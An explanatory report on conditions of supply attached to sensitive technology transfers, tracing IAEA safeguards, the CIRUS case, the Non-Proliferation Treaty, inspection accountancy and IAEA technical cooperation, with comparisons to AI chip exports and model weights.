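# Safety conditions attached to technology transfer, from nuclear and biosafety cooperation to frontier AI

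## What does it mean to attach safety conditions to a technology transfer?

Some technologies are both useful and dangerous. A reactor that generates electricity also produces plutonium, and a computer that forecasts the weather can help design a warhead. Governments have often shared such technologies under conditions of supply, which are duties the recipient accepts in order to receive the technology, such as allowing inspections, following rules for safe operation or limiting how it is used.

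The best-known example began in December 1953, when President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations an international agency to promote peaceful uses of atomic energy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 with authority to spread nuclear technology and, as the US Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards* recounts, to check how states used it. Governments have also attached conditions to exports of computers, to shipments of genetically modified organisms and, in the 2020s, to the chips that run artificial intelligence.

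### What counts as a transfer

Diplomats have sometimes defined "technology transfer" narrowly. The *Draft international code of conduct on the transfer of technology* (1985), which the UN's trade and development body (UNCTAD) tried to negotiate, defines it as the transfer of "systematic knowledge" for making a product, applying a process or rendering a service. The definition excludes the mere sale or lease of goods, so it covers a course that teaches engineers to run a reactor but not the sale of the reactor alone.

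The Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which governments coordinate their nuclear export rules, controls both equipment and knowledge. In the version of its guidelines in the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016), "technology" includes blueprints, manuals and technical assistance such as training or consulting. The guidelines exempt information already in the public domain, so similar controls on another technology would not cover information its makers had published.

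A broad definition of technology transfer, covering goods, materials, knowledge, training, and services delivered remotely, is more useful for comparing nuclear fuel with AI, because much of what a country might receive in AI never crosses a border as a physical object. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis divide what could be shared into resources for building AI (computing power, datasets, expertise), access to finished systems, and a share of the profits.

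An AI transfer can include compute and model weights. Compute is the processing power, supplied by specialised chips, on which AI models are trained and run. A country can import the chips or rent compute over a network from a data centre abroad. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the open release of AI models, treats them as the parameters that define how a model behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model, or train it further and change its behaviour. The weights are a computer file, so copying them costs almost nothing. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download.

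### Safety, security and safeguards

People use "safety conditions" loosely for three different aims, which nuclear officials keep apart.

Safety means preventing accidents. The IAEA (2022) uses the term to cover radiation risks both in normal operation and after an incident. A backup pump that cools a reactor core when the main one fails is a safety measure. Security means preventing theft, sabotage and other malicious acts, for example by posting guards around a store of fresh fuel. Safeguards are checks that the recipient state is not itself diverting material to a forbidden use. For example, an IAEA inspector counts fuel rods and puts a tamper-indicating seal on the store.

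Safety, security and safeguards differ in what they protect against. A backup pump protects against equipment failure. A fence keeps out thieves, whom the recipient government also wants kept out, while a seal guards against the recipient government itself opening the store. A recipient can therefore run much of its own safety and security, perhaps with help, but nobody can rely on it alone to report its own cheating. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) divide the work this way. The recipient's government is responsible for physical protection, at a level agreed with the supplier, and the IAEA applies the safeguards.

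The aims can also conflict. A fire officer wants a door that opens at a push, while a guard wants it locked, which is why the IAEA asks states to plan safety and security together. The word "safeguards" can also cause confusion, because some of its uses have little to do with detecting whether a state has broken its commitments. In American domestic regulation, the word includes guards and physical protection, according to the glossary entry *Safeguards*. AI companies use it for the filters that stop a model from answering harmful requests.

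In a data centre full of imported AI chips, safety would mean testing a model before the operator uses it and having a reliable way to halt one that causes unintended harm. Security would mean locks, staff vetting and network defences to stop anyone from stealing the chips or copying the model's weights. Safeguards would let the supplier find out whether the operator, or the government behind it, was using the chips in ways it had promised not to, such as training a model for a barred military customer.

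The licence terms that the United States adopted in January 2026 for certain chip exports to China and Macau contain elements of both security and safeguards. *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, lists a description of physical security at the site. It also lists customer screening, controls on remote access and, where the data centre rents out computing, a bar on passing weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without authorisation. These terms guard against diversion, as nuclear safeguards do. But the data centre does the screening and the licence applicant vouches for its commitments, whereas an international inspectorate checks compliance with nuclear safeguards.

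### Five features of a condition

Five questions are enough to describe any condition of supply. The suppliers' guidelines give real answers to all of them:

1. What is transferred? The suppliers keep a "trigger list" of nuclear materials and equipment. Some duties reach past the delivered item to whatever the recipient makes with it.
2. What does the recipient promise? It promises not to use a listed item for a nuclear explosive, and not to pass it on unless the next recipient gives the same assurances. For a plant that enriches uranium, suppliers also seek a binding undertaking not to enrich beyond 20 per cent.
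3. Who checks? The IAEA does. If it can no longer do so, supplier and recipient should work out other means of verification.
4. How long does the promise last? For enrichment plants, and for plants that separate plutonium from used fuel, suppliers require assurances of safeguards "in perpetuity". Other conditions could lapse on a date or when the item goes back.
5. What happens on breach? The suppliers consult one another, consider suspending deliveries in the meantime, and may end nuclear trade with the recipient.

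A condition can be strict on one of these points and weak on another. A permanent promise that nobody checks depends on the recipient's good faith, and inspections do little to enforce a condition if their findings have no consequences.

A hypothetical case shows the features at a smaller scale. Suppose a public hospital orders a cobalt-60 source for a radiotherapy machine from a manufacturer abroad. The NRC's *Categories of radiation sources*, a guide by the US nuclear regulator, places such sources in Category 1, the most dangerous of five. Standing near an unshielded source for between a few minutes and an hour would probably be fatal.

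Under the IAEA's voluntary *Guidance on the Import and Export of Radioactive Sources* (2012), the exporting government should confirm before the source leaves that the hospital has its own government's authorisation. It should also check, as far as it can, that the importing country has radiation laws, a regulator and a national register of sources. Then it should ask the importing government for consent and make sure notice of the shipment is sent, if possible at least seven days ahead.

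The hospital receives the source and training for the staff who will use it. It promises to use the source only to treat patients, keep it in a shielded and locked room, not resell it, and return it when it is spent. The importing country's regulator visits the hospital to check compliance. The promise lasts until the manufacturer has the source back. If the hospital breaks it, the regulator can withdraw the authorisation and the exporting government can refuse the next order. Under the guidance, the exporting government should consider past diversion. The shielding is a safety measure and the lock is a security measure. Nuclear safeguards are hardly relevant, because cobalt-60 cannot fuel a nuclear explosive.

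### Who sets the condition

In the hospital's case, two governments set the conditions. More generally, any of four parties may set a condition.

States can write a safety condition into a treaty. Under Article III.2 of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, each party agrees not to supply nuclear material, or equipment specially made for processing it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under safeguards. An international body can also set conditions on its own help. The IAEA's Statute requires the agency to ensure, so far as it is able, that its assistance does not further any military purpose.

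Individual members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group reserve the right to impose extra conditions "as a matter of national policy". The group describes its guidelines as "sets of conditions of supply" in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), but they are not legally binding, and each government decides on licences under its own law.

Finally, the importer can set the condition, as the hospital's government did by deciding whether to consent. The Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on genetically modified organisms, includes importer consent in its rules.

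Who sets a condition largely determines who can change it and whom it protects. A single supplier government can tighten its terms after an election, while amending a treaty requires agreement among its parties. An importer's conditions protect the people who will live near the imported equipment, while a supplier's conditions, at least in nuclear trade, mostly protect people elsewhere.

### Leverage before and after delivery

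The supplier can refuse to send the item at any point before it ships, at the loss of a sale. Once the item arrives, the recipient has what it wanted inside its own borders. The supplier must then take something away or impose a penalty, and either is harder than refusing to ship.

Under the suppliers' guidelines, if the IAEA can no longer apply safeguards and the recipient rejects substitute checks, the recipient should allow the supplier to take the items back. The supplier therefore needs the recipient's cooperation to recover what it has already delivered. Suppliers can suspend or end deliveries on their own, but this affects only future trade.

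A little algebra makes the shift clearer. Let *G* be what the recipient would gain by breaking its promise, *p* the chance that someone detects the breach, and *L* what the recipient would then lose. If it cares only about costs and benefits, it keeps the promise while

*p* × *L* > *G*.

Before delivery, a recipient that rejects the terms does not get the item at all. After delivery, *L* includes only what the supplier or its allies still control. Inspection raises *p* but does not change *L*, so even good inspection cannot make a condition effective if breaching it carries no penalty.

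*L* stays large when the recipient keeps needing new supplies or spare parts. A typical power reactor needs fresh fuel every year or two. Cobalt-60 loses half its strength in a little over five years, so the hospital will need the manufacturer again. *L* is largest with remote access, because a company that serves an AI model over a network can cut off a customer at once. It is smallest with downloaded weights, because the holder needs nothing further from the developer and no one can recall the copies. Chips fall in between, since they run for years without their maker's help, but a buyer who wants to keep up will want the next generation.

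Renewal preserves the supplier's leverage only while the recipient cannot stockpile the item, buy it elsewhere or learn to make it. Teaching is therefore the riskiest transfer for the supplier, which cannot take knowledge back. For established enrichment technology, the Nuclear Suppliers Group wants equipment to go abroad only on terms "that do not permit or enable replication of the facilities". A threat to cut supplies may also be too harmful to carry out. If the exporting government withholds the next cobalt source because the hospital breached its conditions, the harm falls on cancer patients.

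Recipients experience a supplier's leverage as dependence. Clare and colleagues warn that some ways of sharing AI could create dependencies that the leading AI states might use to influence recipients. A government that wants technological independence therefore has reason to prefer chips to rented access, and model weights to either. A cautious supplier would prefer nearly the reverse order.

### Legitimacy and pressure

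Here, a condition is legitimate when the recipient accepts it as rightful. The evidence is what recipient states say, sign, comply with and refuse, all of which is ambiguous. A government that badly needs electricity may sign whatever conditions come with a reactor. Its signature then shows that it wanted the reactor enough to agree to them, but not that it thought them fair.

UNCTAD's draft code would have supplied a general standard. It aimed for transfers on "mutually agreed, fair and reasonable terms", with bargaining positions balanced so that the stronger party could not abuse its strength. The negotiations stalled, and UNCTAD later recalled that its 1992 conference had found no prospect at the time of full agreement on the outstanding issues. Without that standard, one has to judge acceptance from conduct, some of which is stronger evidence than the rest.

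A state's acceptance of a safety condition is stronger evidence that it finds the condition fair if no delivery depends on accepting it, or if the state keeps complying after the supplier has lost its leverage. It is also evidence of this if the state demands the same condition of its own customers. Most members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group are themselves major importers of nuclear items and, according to the group, must give the same assurances as non-members. This is some evidence that they find the terms fair, though they helped write them and non-members did not. A formal protest at signing, or compliance that stops when deliveries do, suggests that the state accepted the condition under pressure.

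The rules on radioactive sources show how hard it is to find a case of purely voluntary acceptance. The IAEA guidance is not binding, and when the agency's governing board approved the original text in 2004, several members stressed that it was voluntary and should not impede commerce. By that September, more than 30 countries had nonetheless declared that they would work towards effective import and export controls. Many governments have also written to the agency's head to support the underlying code of conduct. But an exporting state may take such a letter into account when it decides whether to release a source, so a government that expects to buy one has a practical reason to write.

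Refusals also need careful interpretation, because a state that turns down a reactor that comes with inspections may object to foreign inspectors on principle, or it may have found a seller with less demanding conditions.

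## How did nuclear aid come to depend on inspection?

At first the governments that had nuclear technology tried not to share it. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada decided to keep their knowledge secret until an international system of control existed, and to buy up all the uranium they could. Goldschmidt, the French delegate to the later IAEA negotiations, called this "a perfect policy of non-proliferation" in *When the IAEA was born*. The policy lasted only a few years. The American monopoly ended in 1949, Britain exploded a bomb in 1952, and France decided the same year to build large plutonium-producing reactors. The US government began to worry that other countries would start a nuclear trade without it.

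Eisenhower's speech of 8 December 1953 reversed the policy. He proposed that the nuclear powers give an international agency uranium and other fissionable material from their stockpiles. The agency would work like a bank, storing the material and giving it out for peaceful uses, and it would check only the material it handled. The deposits were meant to gradually reduce the stocks available for bombs.

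The Soviet foreign minister, Molotov, objected that Atoms for Peace would spread weapon-grade material around the world. The American diplomat Gerard Smith later recalled having to explain to his Secretary of State that Molotov understood the technology better. When the Soviets asked how the United States would prevent the spread, Smith's side could answer only that "ways could be found". Fischer, who tells the story in a history of the IAEA, also records that American officials had little confidence in inspection. One task force estimated that a single medium-sized chemical plant would need 40 full-time inspectors. John Hall of the US Atomic Energy Commission asked whether the United States should drop the program, and concluded that it should not, because less careful suppliers would take over the business.

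The United States therefore started exporting before anyone had settled how to inspect. By the end of 1959 it had nuclear cooperation agreements with 42 countries. Under most of them, the IAEA was expected to eventually take over inspections from the Americans. The Soviet Union, which had 26 such agreements by 1968, did not ask for inspections. Its customers promised to use the aid peacefully and to return the used fuel, which would leave them without the plutonium it contained if they kept that promise.

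### The quarrel over the Statute

Eight Western and uranium-producing countries drafted the IAEA's Statute. The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India joined them in 1956, and 81 countries adopted the text that October. The worst dispute was over safeguards. Critics, several of them from developing countries, compared them to colonialism because only countries that asked the agency for help would have to admit inspectors, and the nuclear weapon powers were too advanced to need that help.

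India led the opposition. Its delegate, the physicist Homi Bhabha, objected that under the draft, safeguards would follow nuclear material from one generation to the next. India had its own raw materials and needed help only to get started, yet one early loan could leave it under inspection permanently. Bhabha also thought strict safeguards were illusory, because any nuclear aid, even training, lets a country move its own scientists and money to a weapons programme without inspectors of the aided project seeing it. He proposed that the agency help only countries with no nuclear weapons programme.

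He most resisted a clause letting the agency decide how a country used the plutonium from its reactors and demand that the country deposit the rest. He said this would let the agency's governing board, "23 gentlemen in Vienna", dominate the countries the agency aided. The conference nearly failed over the clause. France and Switzerland resolved the dispute with an amendment letting a country keep the plutonium it needed for research and for reactors it already had or was building. India accepted the amendment and stopped pressing its proposal to exclude countries with weapons programmes.

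India also opposed safeguards on natural uranium, which is unenriched. Fischer notes that India planned to use it in CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada was supplying.

The Statute, reprinted in *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), divides the matter among four articles:

- Article II gives the agency its two aims, to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that its help serves no military purpose.
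- Article III.A.5 lets it apply safeguards to whatever it supplies, to a deal between states if the parties ask, and to any of a state's own nuclear activities if that state asks.
- Article XI covers projects for which a member requests materials or equipment. The member must sign an agreement that rules out military use and accepts safeguards.
- Article XII lists the inspectors' powers. The agency may examine plant designs, require records and send inspectors with access "at all times to all places and data" that the safeguards cover. If a state breaks its undertakings, the board reports it to the UN Security Council, and may cut off aid and call for the return of what the agency or a member supplied.

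Thailand proposed the last part of Article III.A.5, probably at American prompting. Some delegates thought it naïve because they believed no sensible government would ask for inspectors. It later became a legal basis for most IAEA inspections.

The IAEA had strong powers on paper, but a country could join without accepting any inspection. A US government analysis in the National Security Archive predicted that India would soon need no outside help and that the Soviet bloc would make its own arrangements. It expected that only a few countries would then come under the agency's controls, so the general acceptance of the Statute might prove "somewhat illusory". The agency's bank of nuclear material never operated on any scale either, because members of the US Congress preferred to choose the recipients themselves. Fischer's *Looking back* identifies four main tasks that Eisenhower intended for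 the agency, and finds that by 1957 none was likely to happen soon.

### Inspecting only what was supplied

The IAEA first applied safeguards in 1959, to a Japanese research reactor that ran on Canadian uranium. Its first general rules, issued in 1961, covered reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat. In 1965 the agency replaced them with INFCIRC/66, and by 1968 it had extended the new rules to plants that make fuel and to reprocessing plants, which dissolve used fuel to extract the plutonium.

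Agreements based on INFCIRC/66 normally provide item-specific safeguards, which means that inspectors check only the supplied plant or material and whatever is made with it. The rules, which *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints, cover plutonium that a country makes from its own uranium in an imported reactor under safeguards, but not plutonium it makes from the same uranium in a reactor it built itself. If safeguarded material makes up only a fifth of the fissionable material in an otherwise uninspected reactor, only a fifth of the plutonium produced there comes under safeguards.

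Under this system, a supplier could show that its own exports were not going into bombs, but not that the recipient wasn't making bombs some other way. A country could legally run both an inspected reactor and an uninspected one, and engineers trained on the first could work on the second. Bhabha had made much the same point in 1956. India, Pakistan and Israel, which have never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, still have item-specific agreements.

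### CIRUS and the 1974 explosion

CIRUS did not have even this much inspection. Under an agreement of 28 April 1956, described in *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), Canada gave India this research reactor as development aid and trained people to run it. The agreement limited the reactor to peaceful purposes. The United States received a similar promise for the heavy water it supplied, which this type of reactor needs to run on natural uranium.

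No one was responsible for checking. A Canadian official later explained to the Americans, in a memorandum held by the National Security Archive, that the two sides had negotiated the deal before anyone put much stress on safeguards, and that Canada had been unable to add them in a supplementary agreement because the original contained none. The case shows how a supplier loses leverage after delivery. Canada did obtain a safeguards agreement for a later project, the Rajasthan power station, and the IAEA published it.

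The promise was also vague. By 1968 Canadian officials suspected that India might be working on a nuclear device. According to the National Security Archive, India insisted on its freedom to use the technology for "any peaceful purposes", including explosives. At the time, engineers in several countries hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear charges. But a device built for digging could also be used as a weapon, and the United States told India that a programme of peaceful explosions was "tantamount" to developing weapons.

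In March 1972 a Canadian diplomat told the Americans that India could not prepare a nuclear test "without revealing some indication of their intentions", according to a State Department cable. But in an opinion that year, quoted in Schneider's *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974), Canada's own nuclear regulator said that enough material for a first device could easily leave a reactor core and pass for scrap or processing losses.

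On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from CIRUS fuel. The test surprised the United States, partly because its intelligence agencies had not been looking for signs of one (National Security Archive, 2011). Policymakers in the Nixon administration had given the Indian programme a relatively low priority. India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. The Carnegie Endowment (2006) says that India cheated and now admits it was testing a weapon design.

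Inspections at CIRUS would not have been enough without clearer wording. Inspectors could have reported, perhaps in time, that plutonium was leaving for an explosive device, but India could still have answered that the device was peaceful. After 1974, the IAEA's item-specific agreements expressly ruled out "any nuclear explosive device", whatever its stated purpose. Exporting governments also began to coordinate their terms through what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

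### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, provided a more far-reaching remedy, but it did not bind India. Article III requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, whether imported or produced domestically. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and encourages the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information.

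The treaty partly answered the complaint of 1956. An advanced industrial country that needed no help, such as West Germany, now had to admit inspectors on the same terms as a country buying its first reactor. But the treaty exempted the five states that had exploded a bomb before 1967. They later volunteered some civilian plants for IAEA inspection, and they may withdraw a plant whenever they choose. These inspections have usually been the first to be cut when money is short, according to *The IAEA’s Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty’s Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020).

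A committee of nearly 50 countries turned Article III into a model agreement over 82 meetings, and the IAEA published it in 1972 as INFCIRC/153. Agreements based on this model provide comprehensive safeguards, meaning inspection of all nuclear material in a state, wherever it came from. By March 2022, 178 states had one, according to the Arms Control Association.

The model agreement limits the inspectors' task to the "timely detection" of the diversion of significant quantities of material to explosives "or for purposes unknown". Because of the last phrase, the IAEA need not find a bomb or prove that anyone meant to build one. If material is missing and the state cannot reasonably explain why, the agency can report that it cannot verify that there has been no diversion. The treaty leaves a gap because it bans explosives but not all military uses. A state may take material out of inspection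 to fuel a submarine, though as of 2020 none had done so.

### How inspectors check

The state first declares what nuclear material it has and where it is, and sends the IAEA the design of each plant. Inspectors then visit to confirm that each plant matches its design, since material could be removed through an undeclared pipe or hatch.

Next comes material accountancy, which resembles a shop's stocktaking. The IAEA and the state divide each plant into areas, and the operator measures everything that enters or leaves an area. At intervals the operator also takes a full inventory. The discrepancy is then

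material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

In a plant that handles powders and liquids, the discrepancy is almost never zero, because scales drift and residue sticks to the pipes. The inspectors must judge whether it is bigger than these causes would explain, so they audit the books, make their own measurements and send samples to laboratories.

Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. If an inspector counted the fuel in a store in March and the seal is intact in June, inspectors don't need to count it again. They make routine inspections at agreed points in declared plants. The IAEA can also ask for a special inspection, even at an undeclared site, but it must first consult the state.

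The IAEA works to numerical goals for how much missing material its inspectors should be able to detect, and how soon. A "significant quantity" is the amount from which one cannot rule out that a state could make a nuclear weapon, allowing for losses in manufacture. The detection time reflects how long it would take to turn the material into a form usable in weapons. The main values, as Carlson and colleagues give them, are:

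| Material | Significant quantity | Detection time |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 1 year |

### A worked example

A large power reactor of the common type, cooled by ordinary water, discharges about 20 tonnes of used fuel a year, of which about 1 per cent is plutonium. That is about 200 kg of plutonium a year, or 25 significant quantities.

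To notice that one of the 25 has gone, an inspector must detect a loss of 4 per cent. How accurate do the measurements have to be? Let *σ* be the standard error of the plutonium balance, and suppose the inspector will tolerate a false alarm one time in twenty and wants to catch a real loss of 8 kg nineteen times in twenty. The alarm then has to sit 1.645*σ* above zero, and the 8 kg has to lie another 1.645*σ* above the alarm. So

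3.29 × *σ* ≤ 8 kg, which gives *σ* ≤ 2.4 kg,

or about 1.2 per cent of the year's plutonium.

Inspectors don't need to measure so finely at the reactor itself, because the fuel comes in large sealed assemblies that they can count. If each assembly holds about half a tonne of uranium, the reactor discharges some 40 a year, each containing 5 kg of plutonium. Someone diverting plutonium would have to remove two. Inspectors look into the cooling pond for the faint blue glow that used fuel gives off in water, and they leave a camera running.

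Accounting becomes harder when a reprocessing plant chops up the fuel and dissolves it, because there is then nothing to count and the plutonium has to be measured. With a measurement error of 1 per cent, the balance for one reactor's fuel would still pass the test. But a big plant might serve 40 such reactors and handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. An error of 1 per cent is then 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Detecting a loss of 8 kg would require an error of no more than 0.03 per cent. Taking more measurements reduces random errors but doesn't correct for an instrument that always reads slightly high.

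The IAEA has acknowledged that some reprocessing plants are so large that accountancy cannot detect the loss of one significant quantity over a year. Carlson and colleagues describe special guidelines for these plants, where inspectors must rely more on cameras, seals and unattended instruments. Some of these instruments belong to the operator, so the IAEA also needs ways to check that nobody has tampered with the readings.

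### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Accountancy can reveal missing material only if the state declared that material in the first place. The IAEA knew this in the 1970s. Its planners assumed that a state building a bomb would have secret plants, and hoped to catch material moving between those and the declared ones. They did not plan to search for an entirely secret programme. An IAEA paper of the period, quoted by Carlson and colleagues, dismissed inspectors "roaming around in sovereign States" as universally unacceptable. The agency expected some government's intelligence service to find any hidden programme and pass on the information.

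Iraq had joined the treaty and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, yet it ran an extensive undeclared weapons programme by exploiting the IAEA's practice of inspecting only what states declared. Inspectors uncovered the programme after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them the power to visit suspected sites at short notice. Accountancy worked better in North Korea the next year. According to the US Department of Energy, the inspectors' findings there did not match the government's first declaration. They concluded that it was hiding plutonium, but could not say how much.

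The IAEA began to rework its methods in 1993. Existing agreements allowed some of the changes, such as using satellite images and swabbing declared plants for traces of nuclear material. Several member states objected that other changes went beyond what they had signed. The agency put these into a separate agreement, the Additional Protocol, and its board approved the model text in May 1997. The protocol gives inspectors more information and wider access to look for undeclared activity. A state that accepts it must report on its uranium mines, its fuel research, the buildings around its nuclear plants and its exports of nuclear equipment. Inspectors may also visit places the state did not list to resolve doubts, and take samples there.

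The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require its members to accept the protocol, and some have refused. States that do accept it can end up with fewer inspections. The three-month goal for used fuel is based on the possibility that the state may have a secret reprocessing plant ready to process it. Once the IAEA is confident that there is no such plant, it can visit the fuel stores less often. In 2018 it was applying such reduced schedules in 67 states.

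## What must a state accept to receive IAEA technical cooperation?

Besides inspecting nuclear plants, the IAEA gives its members equipment, experts and training through its technical cooperation programme. The programme spent more than $93 million in 122 countries and territories in 2007, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009), an audit for the US Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Much of this aid has little to do with reactors. Projects have helped countries eradicate tsetse flies, control diseases and grow higher-yielding crops.

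An IAEA member that receives technical cooperation must accept conditions that mostly concern the project itself rather than the country's other nuclear activities. The IAEA's governing board approved these conditions in February 1979, and the agency published them as INFCIRC/267. The member does not have to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty or accept comprehensive safeguards or the Additional Protocol.

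### What the recipient decides and what it promises

Under the IAEA's *Revised Guiding Principles and General Operating Rules* (1979), the requesting government defines the "nature, extent and scope" of the aid, and what the agency provides must match the request. IAEA staff may help write the request if the government asks them to. Aid goes only to or through governments, so a university cannot apply on its own.

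The IAEA may not attach to its assistance "political, economic, military or other conditions incompatible with the provisions" of its Statute. This is narrower than a ban on all political conditions. The Statute itself allows the Board to cut off aid to a state that breaks its safeguards undertakings. But it gives officials no obvious basis for turning down a government because it is repressive or is quarrelling with a large donor.

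A state that receives IAEA technical cooperation must use it only for peaceful purposes, which excludes "any military purpose" and research on any nuclear explosive device. The rules therefore bar aid for submarine fuel, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid, and for nuclear explosions described as peaceful, as India described its 1974 test.

A state that accepts IAEA technical cooperation must apply the agency's safety standards, "where relevant", to work that uses the aid. The standards are otherwise voluntary. For example, a hospital that receives a radiotherapy machine must follow them when it uses that machine, but the country's other hospitals need not. The agency's recommendations on guarding nuclear plants and material apply on the same terms.

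A government signs a Revised Supplementary Agreement before it receives any aid. In it, the government declares that everything resulting from the aid will be used peacefully and accepts safeguards if the project needs them (Barretto and Cetto, IAEA Bulletin, 2005).

These rules apply no matter who pays. Most of the money comes from a common fund to which members contribute voluntarily, and a donor cannot earmark its share. But a donor that gives extra money can choose the project and the country. The agency did not favour members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Barretto and Cetto recall that from the 1970s to the 1990s many important donors clearly preferred to spend their extra money in those countries.

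### When a project triggers safeguards

An annex to INFCIRC/267, which the Board adopted in 1977, sets out when a project needs safeguards. The project must fall in one of four "sensitive technological areas":

- uranium enrichment
- reprocessing of used fuel
- production of heavy water
- handling of plutonium, including making fuel from it.

The aid must also make a "substantial contribution" to the project. The Board did not set a threshold in money or equipment because it thought a precise one too hard to write. The Secretariat, the IAEA's permanent staff, judges each case by the information the agency would transfer, the importance of the equipment and the size of the project. If the recipient disagrees, the Board decides.

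The annex exempts information that is "freely available to the public", such as journal articles, conference proceedings and unclassified reports. A state can use this information for enrichment research without triggering safeguards, even if the IAEA supplied it. The exemption applies however useful the information would be to a weapons programme. There is a practical case for it, since a state could read the same article without the agency's help, and inspectors have nothing to count or seal.

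Conferences, training courses and shared databases also need no safeguards. Fellowships, which pay for scientists to study abroad, normally need none either, but the Secretariat must tell the Board if it thinks a state's fellowships add up to a substantial contribution to a sensitive project.

Once a project meets both tests, a state with a suitable safeguards agreement, such as a comprehensive one, has nothing more to sign. Before delivery, any other state must conclude an agreement covering the materials and plants that use the transferred technology. Since most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have comprehensive agreements, the annex adds an inspection duty mainly for states outside the treaty and for members that have not yet concluded one.

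### One request, from outline to delivery

Suppose a government wants to make radioactive isotopes for hospital scans. It asks the IAEA for two visiting experts, fellowships for four of its chemists, and a hot cell, which is a shielded room where technicians handle radioactive material by remote control.

The government first submits an outline called a programme note. For projects in 2028 and 2029, an IAEA circular set a deadline of 31 May 2026 and advised members to plan on the same budget as in the previous cycle. An official in the recipient country then works with IAEA staff, including a project manager and a specialist in the technology, to turn the outline into a full proposal.

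The IAEA's Safeguards Department, which runs the inspections, also examines the proposal. It has reviewed projects for proliferation risks since 2004, including each request to buy equipment. Making isotopes for hospitals is not one of the four sensitive areas, but reprocessing is, and technicians can use a hot cell for either. The reviewers would need to know how much material the cell could handle, how thick its shielding was and what chemical equipment it contained. A small cell might raise no concern, while a larger one could count as a substantial contribution to reprocessing.

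If it did, a country with comprehensive safeguards would already have an agreement covering any nuclear material in the cell. A country with only item-specific safeguards might have to sign a new agreement covering the cell before the IAEA could deliver it.

The Secretariat usually decides by July of the approval year which proposals to support. These go to the Board's Technical Assistance and Cooperation Committee in November, where the Director General must point out any that may need safeguards. The Board then gives final approval, which lasts for the life of the project. If the timetable matches the previous cycle's, the Board will vote on this request in November 2027.

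The Director General can later approve small changes, such as different equipment, if the government agrees. But if the project requires safeguards, the Board must approve any change in advance. Under the 1979 rules, the Director General approves fellowships, including the four chemists', and reports them to the Board afterwards.

### Who received the aid

In 1997, in the first of its two audits of the programme, the GAO found that the vast majority of projects did not transfer sensitive nuclear materials or technology, but that some nuclear aid had gone to countries that posed a proliferation risk. It recommended that the US government systematically review proposals from such countries before the IAEA approved them.

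For the second audit, in 2009, the GAO analysed the agency's financial records for 1997 to 2007 and interviewed American and IAEA officials. It found that the IAEA did not restrict aid according to a country's standing under the Non-Proliferation Treaty or its safeguards agreements. The groups in this table overlap:

| Recipients | Period | Aid |
|---|---|---|
| Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, which the US listed as state sponsors of terrorism | 1997–2007 | $55.7 million |
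| India, Israel and Pakistan, outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1997–2007 | $24.6 million |
| 17 states and territories without comprehensive safeguards in force | 2007 | $6.7 million |
| 62 states and territories without an Additional Protocol in force | 2007 | $43.2 million |

None of these payments broke the IAEA's rules, and states without an Additional Protocol had not broken any promise by lacking one. The American terrorism list is one government's judgement, and aid to the four listed countries averaged only about $1.3 million per country a year. India took part only in regional projects. Israel and Pakistan had 63 national projects between them, on subjects such as fruit flies, nuclear medicine and reactor safety.

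Aid to the third group is harder to defend. Of its 17 members, 13 had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and missed its 18-month deadline for bringing into force a safeguards agreement, which would let the agency inspect them, most by many years. But several of these states, such as Benin, Chad and Sierra Leone, had little for inspectors to check. Withholding aid might have hurried them into signing, but it would also have delayed medical and farming projects.

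The head of the technical cooperation programme told the GAO that "there are no good countries and there are no bad countries" in it. She thought engaging as many countries as possible was more important than excluding some for political reasons. Other officials said that the Secretariat could not make safeguards agreements a condition of aid unless the member states decided to do so.

The United States did not press for such a decision. With its annual pledge, it asked the IAEA to consider each recipient's safeguards status and to give preference to members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But it paid almost its full share whatever the agency did, holding back only a portion for projects in Cuba. The State Department thought full payment helped maintain other countries' support for inspections. It also argued that withholding money would not stop a particular project, because all contributions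 go into one fund.

Even paying into the technical cooperation fund was not a strict condition for receiving aid. In 2007, 62 members paid less than the agency expected, and 47 of them paid nothing. The GAO wanted the IAEA to reduce aid to countries that did not pay, but the State Department worried that cuts would hurt the poorest countries.

### What reviewers could see

After the 1997 audit, scientists at the US national laboratories began checking technical cooperation proposals for proliferation risks. For 1,519 of the 1,565 proposals they reviewed between 1998 and 2006 (97 per cent), they received only the project's title. The IAEA treats a proposal as confidential while it and the recipient are preparing it, so other governments have no formal way to obtain the details.

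The scientists flagged 43 proposals because they saw a potential risk or needed more information. The IAEA later approved at least 34 of them. Its Secretariat turned down three and the Board refused one. The GAO did not establish what happened to the other five.

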